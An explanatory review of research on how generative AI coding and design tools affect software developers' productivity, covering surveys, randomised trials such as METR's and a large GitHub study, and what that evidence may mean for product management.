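# Generative AI in software engineering and product design: the evidence so far, and what it suggests for product management

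## How software products are made, and where AI tools enter the work

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or screen layouts from a written request. Software engineers began using it in their daily work in 2022, and product designers followed. Researchers have since run trials with engineers and analysed their activity records, and some companies have published what happened after they bought the tools. There is much less evidence about product managers, who decide with a team what to build and why, and who answer for the result. The experience of engineers and designers is therefore the best available guide to what may happen in product management, but to use it well, readers need to know how the three jobs fit together and how good the evidence is.

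### One feature, from brief to release

An online shop might find that customers often fill a basket and then leave at the payment step. The product manager looks into why, talks to customer support and the finance team, and writes a brief for a new checkout page. The brief describes the problem, who it affects, what would count as success (such as more customers completing payment), and what the team will leave for later, such as gift cards.

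A product designer works out how the page should behave. She sketches several versions, builds a clickable prototype of the best one, and watches a few customers try to pay with it. Then she revises it and decides how the page should handle a declined card, a very small phone, or a customer who uses a screen reader.

From this point the work leaves a detailed record, which is a large part of why so much of the research concerns engineers. The team keeps its code in a version-control system, nearly always Git, and coordinates through a platform such as GitHub, where an "issue" describes each task. An engineer takes the checkout issue and creates a branch, a separate version of the code that she can change without disturbing anyone else. Each time she finishes a coherent piece, such as the check on the card's expiry date, she saves it as a commit, a set of related changes that she can later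 undo.

When the page works, she submits a pull request, which proposes her changes to the rest of the team. In code review, a colleague, sometimes with the help of an automated tool, reads the changes, asks for corrections and then merges them into the main code. The team packages the new version as a release and makes it available to customers, perhaps to a small fraction at first. The product manager then checks whether more people complete their payments.

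Work usually moves back and forth between stages. Suppose the reviewer notices that the page breaks when an order has two delivery addresses. Fixing the code may take an hour, but the product manager and the designer first have to decide whether the shop should support two addresses. Writing code is only one part of the process, and much of the rest is deciding, checking and waiting.

### Coding tools and prompt-to-design tools

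*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, sorts AI coding tools into three generations by how much of the work developers hand over to them.

Code completion tools came first. GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and competitors followed from late 2022. These tools work inside the program where the engineer writes code and suggest the next lines as she types. If she writes a comment such as "reject cards that have expired", the tool proposes code for that check, and she accepts it or keeps typing. Many developers also began to ask chatbots about code and paste in the answers. Demirer and colleagues do not treat chatbots as a separate generation of tools, because people use them on many platforms and for many things besides code.

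Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, spread from early 2025. An engineer might ask one to add a discount-code field to a checkout page. The agent searches the project, edits the page, the pricing code and the tests, runs those tests and corrects its own errors. The engineer watches, approves or rejects the changes, and stays responsible for what goes into the codebase.

An engineer does not need to watch an autonomous agent while it works. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced one that can be assigned an issue like a human colleague. It starts up on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and prepares a draft pull request, then notifies the engineer when it has finished. The distinction between autonomous and interactive agents has since blurred. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work in both ways, and the two uses differ mostly in the size of the task and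 how closely the developer supervises it.

Prompt-to-design tools turn a written request into screens or a clickable prototype. Vercel released v0 in 2023, Lovable followed in 2024, and Figma, which makes a widely used design program, added Figma Make in 2025. A designer, or a product manager who cannot draw, can type "a checkout page with saved addresses and one large payment button" and have a prototype within minutes. Demirer and colleagues excluded Lovable and Replit, a similar tool, from their data because such tools mainly serve people who are not developers. Their results therefore cover little of the prototyping that product managers do themselves.

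The table below shows where each generation of AI tools enters the engineer's part of the process, following Demirer and colleagues' model of software production.

| Stage | Code completion | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Speeds up the developer | Writes them; the developer checks | Writes them, with little or no checking on the way |
| Changes across files | No part | Makes them; the developer checks | Makes them, with little or no checking on the way |
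| Commits | No part | Helps the developer, for instance by summarising changes | Creates them |
| Pull requests | No part | Helps the developer | Opens them; a person still reviews before merging |
| Releases | No part | No part | No part |

The last row is a simplification, since some developers use AI around releases. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% to find errors, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers were using.

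### How many developers use them

In a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, 90% used a coding agent at work at least once a week, and 68% used one daily (JetBrains, *AI Coding Agents*, 2026). JetBrains sells coding tools, so it has an interest in the result, but it weighted the responses by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products.

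Developers took up AI tools quickly. In Stack Overflow's annual survey, 44% of developers used them in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Google's DORA programme, which has studied software teams for over a decade, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 edition, and Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*, called AI a "near-universal" part of the developer's toolkit.

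Daily use of agents is less certain. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents to an April 2026 poll used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. Among developers alone the share was 40%, compared with the 68% that JetBrains found a month or more later. Growth may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the two organisations surveyed different people and asked different questions. Together, the surveys support only a rough estimate of between two fifths and two thirds of developers.

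Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) gives two reasons to read even the long-running Stack Overflow survey series with care. The respondents are volunteers whom Stack Overflow recruits mostly through its own channels, such as its site and mailing list, so frequent visitors are more likely to answer. In 2026 the company also changed the question from AI tools "in your development process" to AI tools or agents "in your role at work", so a jump between 2025 and 2026 could come partly from the new wording.

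Developers use AI tools more than they trust them. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, and 48% of those who answered the question on trust said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions. Because of that attitude, someone still reads the code for the checkout page.

Developers' choice of AI tool has changed even faster than their use of AI. JetBrains found that 18% of developers used Claude Code at work in January 2026 and 39% did in May to July, while Copilot use fell from 29% to 21% in a year. A careful study of one tool takes about a year to plan, run and publish, and by then many engineers have often dropped the tool.

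### How researchers measure the effect

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of an AI tool's effect. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or which of a person's tasks allow it, as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, did with experienced open-source developers in 2025. Because the choice is random, any large difference between the two groups probably comes from the tool. But trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small, and many use short exercises that the researchers invented. The results also depend on who agrees to take part. If engineers who love AI stay away because they refuse to work without it, the results describe only those who remain. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it.

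Where nobody drew lots, economists compare people who adopted a tool with people who adopted it later or not at all. Suppose one group of engineers gets an agent in January and goes from 10 merged pull requests a month to 14. A second group, which must wait until July, goes from 10 to 12 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(14 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 2 pull requests a month.

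A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 4, but the difference-in-differences method also subtracts the change in the comparison group. An event study repeats that calculation for each week or month before and after adoption, so readers can see whether the groups were already diverging beforehand.

The weakness of this kind of study is that people rarely adopt a tool at random. An engineer may install an agent because a big project is about to start, and the project then inflates the agent's apparent effect. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier and over the 12 weeks before it. They used the earlier year because by 2025 many supposed non-adopters were using AI privately. As checks, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI and compared their estimate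 for code completion with that of an earlier field experiment. Their results are therefore more believable than most of this kind, although the estimate could still include the effect of anything else that sped up coding that year.

Usage logs, the records that tools and platforms keep automatically, are large and show exactly what people did. They do not show what those people would have done without the tool, and they count activity, which may be a poor measure of value. In the GitHub study, for example, developers increased their commits far more than their releases. Logs also cover only the work that researchers can see. Demirer and colleagues relied mainly on public code, and they note that their data exclude software that companies build for internal use.

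Self-reports are easy to collect and are often the only way to measure things like fatigue or satisfaction, but they are unstable. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% between two annual surveys by Atlassian, a maker of work-tracking software. Coding tools did not get that much worse in a year. More likely, people's idea of a normal week changed, different people responded, or developers began to subtract the time they spend correcting the output. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, at least one of the two figures is a bad estimate of hours saved.

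### Speed gain and value gain

Even a perfect measurement can be the wrong one for the question. A speed gain is how much faster people do given tasks. A value gain is how much more all of a person's work is worth, and it is nearly always smaller.

Consider an engineer who works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing code. A tool halves that time. Her speed gain on coding is 100%, but it frees only 5 hours, and if she fills them with the same mix of work as before, her output rises by 40/35, or about 14%. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, gives the overall factor as

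1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of time that the tool affects and s is the factor by which it speeds up that share. With p at one quarter, even a tool that writes code instantly raises her output by only a third.

Now suppose she spends the 5 free hours building five small internal dashboards with AI. Each would have taken 8 hours by hand, and nobody had built them because the team would never have given up more than 1 hour of her time for one. If output is measured in hours of hand work, she has done 40 hours of ordinary work and 40 hours of dashboards that week, so her output seems to have doubled. But the dashboards were worth at most 5 hours of her time to the team, which is a gain of at most 12.5% over her ordinary work. If asked how much time AI saved her that week, she could honestly answer in hours of hand work. The value gained depends on what people choose to do with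 the time they save, and in most teams that choice belongs partly to the product manager.

### Why the results are hard to compare

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the effects of coding assistants. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on these tools, 27 that set out to measure productivity and 18 on related outcomes such as satisfaction. It found 187 different measures, of which the typical paper used about five. Three quarters of the studies observed their participants only once, and the samples ranged from 5 people to 88,022.

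Studies that appear to measure the same thing may not be comparable. Some researchers measured task time in seconds, minutes or hours, some reported a percentage change, and others asked participants to rate their agreement with a statement. Some timed a pull request until a colleague approved it, others until the team merged it, which may happen days later. Wittig and colleagues concluded that they could not average the results, so they recorded only the direction of each.

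Of 167 results, 63% were positive, 10% negative and 23% neutral. Results based on participants' perceptions were positive 71% of the time, compared with 55% for objective measurements. The statistical tests on this gap are exploratory, because one paper could contribute several results. One cause of the gap is the wording of the questionnaires. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that the tool slowed them down, and their answer doesn't show which.

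The studies also differ in which outside influences they consider. Wittig and colleagues found 44 across the 27 productivity papers. The METR trial included 21 of them, while the median paper discussed one. Developer experience came up most often, in six papers. Junior developers mostly seemed to gain more from AI, while findings for senior developers ranged from gains to no detectable effect to a decline.

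## Randomised trials of coding tools, 2022 to 2026

Randomised trials of AI coding tools have found effects ranging from more than double the speed to a slowdown of about a fifth. Differences in the tools, participants and tasks explain much of this range.

### A toy web server, 2022

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub put Copilot on general sale, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). The researchers gave Copilot to 45 of the programmers, chosen at random. All 95 had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that answered each request with the right file or error code. The researchers supplied twelve automatic tests and timed how long each programmer took to pass them all. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than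 two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a 55.8% reduction. Peng and colleagues call this "55.8% faster", which understates the gain, because the Copilot group worked at about 2.3 times the speed. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, was wide, running from a 21% saving to an 89% saving. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, but the group was small enough that this could be chance.

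The task suited Copilot. A small web server is self-contained, requires no knowledge of anyone else's code, and probably resembles much of the code Copilot's model was trained on. The programmers could read the tests, so they did not have to work out what the program should do. For the checkout page, the equivalent would be writing only the code that checks the card's expiry date. Peng and colleagues did not assess the quality of the code, and three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

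### Three companies, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer each ran an experiment with their own staff to decide how widely to introduce Copilot. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 4,867 developers from these experiments. Their main measure was pull requests completed per developer per week, since the companies already logged them and a pull request is roughly one unit of work.

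| Company | Developers | Trial period | How developers got access | Change in weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 to April 2023 | A random half received an email invitation | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 316 | July to December 2023 | A random 61% received an invitation, training and encouragement from managers | +18% | 19 points |
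| Manufacturer | 3,030 | September to October 2023 | Everyone received an invitation, in random order over about six weeks | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined | 4,867 | | | +26% | 10 points |

The standard error measures how noisy an estimate is, and an estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance. Of the three companies' estimates, only Microsoft's is further from zero than that. The combined estimate, which gives more weight to the more precise ones, is as well, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 6% to 46%.

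These percentages describe developers who used Copilot, and many who could have used it did not. At Microsoft only 8.5% of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails in February 2023 to bring the share to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, the invited group produced 3.9% more pull requests than the others. But the invitation had raised the share of people using Copilot by only about 18 percentage points on average over those weeks. If the invitation made no difference to people who ignored it, the whole 3.9% must come from that 18%, so the effect on each user is

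3.9% / 0.176 ≈ 22%.

Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate. Cui and colleagues' preferred version gives more weight to the weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot, which brings the figure for Microsoft to 27%. A manager who buys licences and lets people decide whether to use them should expect a figure closer to the 3.9%, at least at first.

The estimates are so noisy because pull requests are rare and uneven. Before the trial, developers completed an average of 0.86 a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, and in most weeks most people completed none. Cui and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the estimates differ between companies, but say they cannot separate them with only three companies. Accenture's developers were changing their clients' live systems, so each pull request went through several rounds of checks. They also worked for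 many industries, probably in a wider range of programming languages, some of them rare in Copilot's training data. Their managers pushed them to use the tool, whereas Microsoft's developers mostly chose it themselves, and people who expect to benefit are the most likely to choose it.

They also publish data from an earlier Accenture experiment. The company started it in April 2023 and abandoned it after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among those who stayed, Copilot was estimated to reduce pull requests by 39%, with a standard error of 37 points and incomplete records of who had used it. This result is almost uninformative by itself, but including it lowers the combined estimated gain from 26% to 21%.

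At Microsoft, the estimated gains from Copilot were larger for newer and more junior developers. Developers with less than the median tenure completed 39% more pull requests with the tool, compared with 13% for those with longer tenure. The increase was 40% for junior grades and 7% for senior grades. Neither gap is statistically significant, but newer staff were also more likely to take up Copilot and keep using it, and Peng and colleagues had found larger gains among less experienced freelancers.

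The main weakness of counting pull requests is that they have no fixed size. If Copilot leads a developer to split one change into two, the count doubles for the same amount of work.

### Experienced developers on their own projects, early 2025

METR designed its trial to avoid that problem by defining the tasks before anyone knew whether they would involve AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who maintain open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

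Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke large ones into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an early interactive agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their hours, and earned $150 an hour. The 246 tasks took about two hours each.

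The researchers estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Including the forecast made a real difference. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by the developers' forecasts those tasks also happened to be slightly harder. With that difference removed, tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

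This result contradicted the forecasts. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists whom METR asked predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. After the trial the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%, an error of about 39 percentage points. They estimated the relative length of tasks fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

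### Why AI may have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. A trial with 16 people could not test so many explanations properly, and they describe this analysis as speculative.

AI seems to have helped less where developers had more expertise. It slowed them more on kinds of task they had done often and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. One developer estimated that a task involving an unfamiliar Git feature would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that no agent could do better than he could on a specialised part of the code that he maintained. The projects were also big, and developers described the tool making stray edits in unrelated files. Much of their knowledge of the code was unwritten, such as why an odd line had to stay so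 that older versions kept working.

The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to what they accepted. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting for it about 4%.

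The developers were free to work without the AI but kept using it even though it slowed them down, most likely because, as described above, they believed it was saving them time. They may also have accepted some loss of speed because the work felt more comfortable. Several said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

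The developers may also have done more with AI than the task required. On tasks with AI they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, although that difference could be chance. If the additions were useful, the extra time was not all wasted. But developers who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed less than the others, which counts against extra work as an explanation for the slowdown.

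The researchers' checks did not support several objections to the experiment. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. The researchers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, and timing the tasks from the recordings instead of self-reports gave nearly the same result.

It is less clear whether the developers lacked practice. The only developer who first reported more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor worked faster with AI, which suggested that skill builds slowly. A second developer later told the researchers that he had under-reported his experience and had more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers combined the two developers' tasks.

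Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, before Claude 4 came out. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result might not last and might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

### The late-2025 trial and its missing data

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex had begun to spread. It covered 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some small and recent. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were too unreliable to show the current effect of AI.

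METR (2026) reported that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but selection effects among both the people and the tasks were a more serious problem.

Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Those who did take part probably gain less from AI than those who refused, so the measured gain is probably too small.

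METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Lower pay makes it easier to refuse, which pushes the estimate in the same direction, although METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more. The pay cut also means nobody can tell how much of the increase in refusals came from better tools.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Suppose a developer has four tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts her total time from 28 hours to 9.2, or by two thirds. If she leaves out the fifth task, the trial records a cut from 8 hours to 7.2, or 10%. Real tasks are rarely so lopsided, but leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most always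 makes the measured gain smaller.

Others submitted tasks but did not finish them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned this way. If people gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI is too short, and the measured gain from AI is again too small.

The effect of running several agents at once is harder to predict. Suppose an agent spends an hour on a bug, and the developer works on something unrelated for 50 minutes of that hour. Recording the full hour makes AI look slow, while recording only the other ten minutes makes it look very fast, perhaps faster than it was, because that leaves out the time lost switching between tasks. METR concluded only that the recorded times were unreliable for people who worked this way.

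Some developers also said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed with and without AI, which could distort the comparison either way. Some had begun to choose tasks that suit agents, so the time saved on those tasks may overstate how much more valuable their work had become.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the measured one, and that developers were getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Missing developers and tasks probably distorted the measurement only to a limited extent, since most of both were included.

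In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) used METR's public data to make a rough estimate of the effect of the missing tasks and developers. Across the whole sample, AI cut the time by 6%. The cut was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones looked like the best cases in the data, which gave a cut of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose a method that favours a high estimate. But the missing tasks could also be unlike anything in the data, as the developer with the twenty-hour tasks suggests, and then even 20% would be too low.

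### Felt speed and measured speed

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about what they thought they gained from AI. The median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast at their tasks. Median estimates of how much more their work was worth were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected the speed gain to be larger than the gain in value.

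METR gives several reasons to doubt these numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, while METR's own staff and their contacts responded at a much higher rate. Two of the questions about value should have produced matching answers but did not. METR's staff, who know the early-2025 result well, reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because that knowledge made them more careful or too sceptical. The researchers also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could inspect public work by two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

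The respondents also estimated, looking back, that their work with AI in March 2025 was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without it. AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial during the same period. The two groups did different work, and 37% of the survey's respondents were academics or PhD students, so both figures could be right. But the developers in the trial had also been sure that AI was helping them.

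Self-reports can err in either direction. Peng and colleagues asked their freelancers how much Copilot had helped, and the average guess was 35%, well below the measured gain. The freelancers without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, also guessed 35% on average. METR's developers forecast a gain of 24% and, after weeks of use, estimated it at 20%. In both trials, people seem to have reported roughly what they had expected from the start, with little change after using the tool. If so, answers to similar questions in company surveys may reflect the tool's reputation more than its effect.

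Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to avoid relying on volunteers or opinions. It asked three AI models to estimate how long each pull request by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's estimated total for the day exceeded 24 hours on 8% of working days, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the figures only as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

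### METR's work in late 2026

In February METR had listed several ways to repair its trials, including giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model further. It randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, which removes the main reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot shows only how much better one model is than another, on a task where success is easy to measure, so its result cannot be added to the earlier percentages.

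METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. This was not a trial, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

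### Why the results differ

The table converts each trial's result to the speed of work with AI as a multiple of the speed without it. For the company experiments, speed is measured in completed pull requests.

| Trial | Tools | Work | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Code completion | One small new program, the same for everyone | 2.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022 to 2023 | Code completion | Ordinary work at three companies | 1.26 |
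| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Chat and early interactive agents | Short tasks in large projects the developers knew well | 0.84 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Newer agents | Their own projects, without the tasks they held back | 1.22 |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | Newer agents | A wider mix of projects, without the tasks they held back | 1.04 |

Better tools cannot be the whole explanation, since the weakest tools in the table produced the largest gain, but they do seem to matter when other conditions are similar. Ten of METR's developers worked in both trials, and the estimate moved from a slowdown for the full group of 16 to an 18% saving for those ten. This suggests that better tools helped, but the two intervals overlap, and the second trial paid developers less and is missing many tasks. The pilot with Fable 5 is a cleaner test and also suggests that better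 tools help. Figures from early 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what the same developers could do with the models of late 2026.

Developers' familiarity with the code also seems to matter. Newer staff at Microsoft tended to gain more, and METR's developers lost the most time on the kinds of task they knew best. An expert already knows what to change, so the AI saves her little thinking and gives her more to read. The late-2025 data do not fit this explanation neatly, because the new developers, some of whom worked on smaller and younger projects, gained less than the returning ones, who knew their large projects very well. But so much data is missing that the difference between the two groups may mean nothing.

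The type of task is probably the main reason the results differ. The freelancers' web server was new and self-contained, with tests that showed exactly when the program was finished. In METR's projects, each change had to fit a million lines of existing code and satisfy a demanding reviewer. Small, new projects leave a person less to explain to the AI and less to check afterwards, though they aren't necessarily easy. Results vary similarly in other experiments. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own rollout, lists several controlled experiments in which people finished faster with AI, and a few in which the difference was not significant or people spent a lot of time checking the output.

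## What 100,000 GitHub developers produced with each generation of tool

Most trials of coding tools measure output only up to a finished task or pull request, so they can't show how much of the gain reaches the people who use the software. Demirer and colleagues measured what more than 100,000 GitHub developers produced at each stage, from lines of code to releases, and checked app stores to see whether people used the extra software. AI tools greatly increased the amount of code, but releases rose much less, and total use of new apps did not rise.

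### Who the developers were

Public GitHub records show each developer's commits and pull requests, but often not whether AI helped with them. The researchers therefore obtained confidential Microsoft records of who subscribed to Copilot and which of its functions they used. Some tools also leave public traces. Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md, so the researchers dated a developer's adoption of the tool from their first commit to such a file. Codex marks its branches with its own name, and Copilot's autonomous agent opens pull requests from its own account.

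The sample includes 14,026 people who subscribed to Copilot between June and December 2022, when it offered only code completion. The others adopted an agent in 2025: 17,346 adopted Claude Code, 5,186 Copilot's interactive agent, 41,139 Codex and 57,377 Copilot's autonomous agent. Someone who adopted two agents counts twice. The sample is limited to people who had made commits at least eleven weeks before adopting, which excludes those who opened an account just to try the AI.

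Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, according to the disclosure on the paper's National Bureau of Economic Research page. It is somewhat reassuring that the interactive agent in Microsoft's Copilot shows the smallest gains of any agent in the study.

The researchers paired each adopter with a developer from a year earlier who never adopted any of the tools. If someone first used Codex on September 10, 2025, her partner must have opened a pull request on September 10, 2024, so that both were active on the day. From the developers who met that condition, the researchers chose the one whose number of commits over the previous eleven weeks was closest to hers. The one-year gap avoids partners who were using AI privately. It also avoids comparing adopters with people who still shunned AI in 2025, who may have been less active developers to begin with.

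The paired developers were similar in commits, but before adoption the typical Claude Code user changed 1,618 lines of code a week, while the typical partner changed 468. The study compares each person with their own past, so this gap does not by itself bias the result, but it suggests that the two groups were doing somewhat different work.

### What rose, and by how much

The researchers divided each developer's weekly output by her average before adoption, subtracted the same ratio for her partner, and averaged the differences. The table gives the results for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, which the researchers prefer because many people experiment heavily with a new tool in the first weeks. "Projects" means the number of separate code repositories a developer contributed to in a week.

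| Stage | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

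The study's best-known figures are cumulative. Code completion raised commits by roughly 40%, code completion and interactive agents together by about 140%, and all three generations by about 180%. By the same method, all three generations raised the number of projects by only about 50% and releases by about 30%.

The effect of each kind of tool is in its own column. Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. These figures, rather than the 180%, apply to a company whose engineers already have code completion and are about to get an interactive agent.

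The cumulative figures are also rougher than they look, because they add together gains by quite different people. No developer in the data was observed moving through all three generations of tool. Those who took up code completion in 2022 made about 18 commits a week beforehand, while those who took up agents in 2025 made about 6.

Adding the gains may also be wrong. If the 2025 adopters were already using code completion, the later gains came on top of a higher starting point, so the effects should be multiplied, giving 3.3 times the original commits (1.36 × 2.43) instead of 2.8. But if an agent writes whole files, code completion has little left to add, and even the sum is too high.

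People who adopt an autonomous agent also start using interactive agents about five times as much, so the researchers had to separate the two effects. They counted commits in the autonomous agent's own pull requests as the autonomous effect and changes in all other commits as the interactive effect. If an autonomous agent does work that a developer would have done herself, her own commits fall, and this method counts the drop as part of the interactive effect.

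### Who gained most

These percentages give a weekend hobbyist the same weight as a full-time engineer. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

Less active developers gained much more in percentage terms. With interactive agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and 62% among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. With autonomous agents, the gains ranged from 105% for the least active quarter to 7% for the most active.

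For interactive agents, Demirer and colleagues also measured the change in total output within each tenth of developers. Commits rose 12% for the tenth who had made the most commits, while releases did not rise for the tenth who had released the most (the estimate is −0.7%, with a standard error of 2 points). An employer whose engineers commit code every day should probably expect results closer to these figures than to the averages in the table. Demirer and colleagues do not stress this, but they note that the breakdown shows the effect on very active developers.

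Results also varied by tool. Commits rose 199% among people who adopted Claude Code, 94% among those who adopted Codex (not counting commits by its autonomous agent) and 43% among those who adopted Copilot's interactive agent. Claude Code may be the better tool, but it may also attract skilled programmers who would gain more from any tool, because it runs mainly from a text command line. The study cannot separate these explanations.

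The differences are larger for releases. Claude Code adopters issued 29% more, while the estimated effects for Codex and Copilot's interactive agent are close to zero. Releases rose 38% among adopters of Copilot's autonomous agent, so most of the overall 20% increase comes from them and Claude Code adopters.

Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch and were followed through 2025, the gain shrank and then levelled off over the summer and autumn. It rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November. Developers who adopted code completion in mid-2022 showed no such late rise, and the model behind that tool did not change during the period. This suggests that better models raised the gains more than practice did, though the evidence is one jump in one group of early adopters. It also means that estimates from 2025 probably understate what the models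 of late 2026 can do.

### Checks on the estimates

In the weeks before adoption, adopters and their partners followed nearly the same trends at every stage of the work, which is consistent with the tool having caused the later difference.

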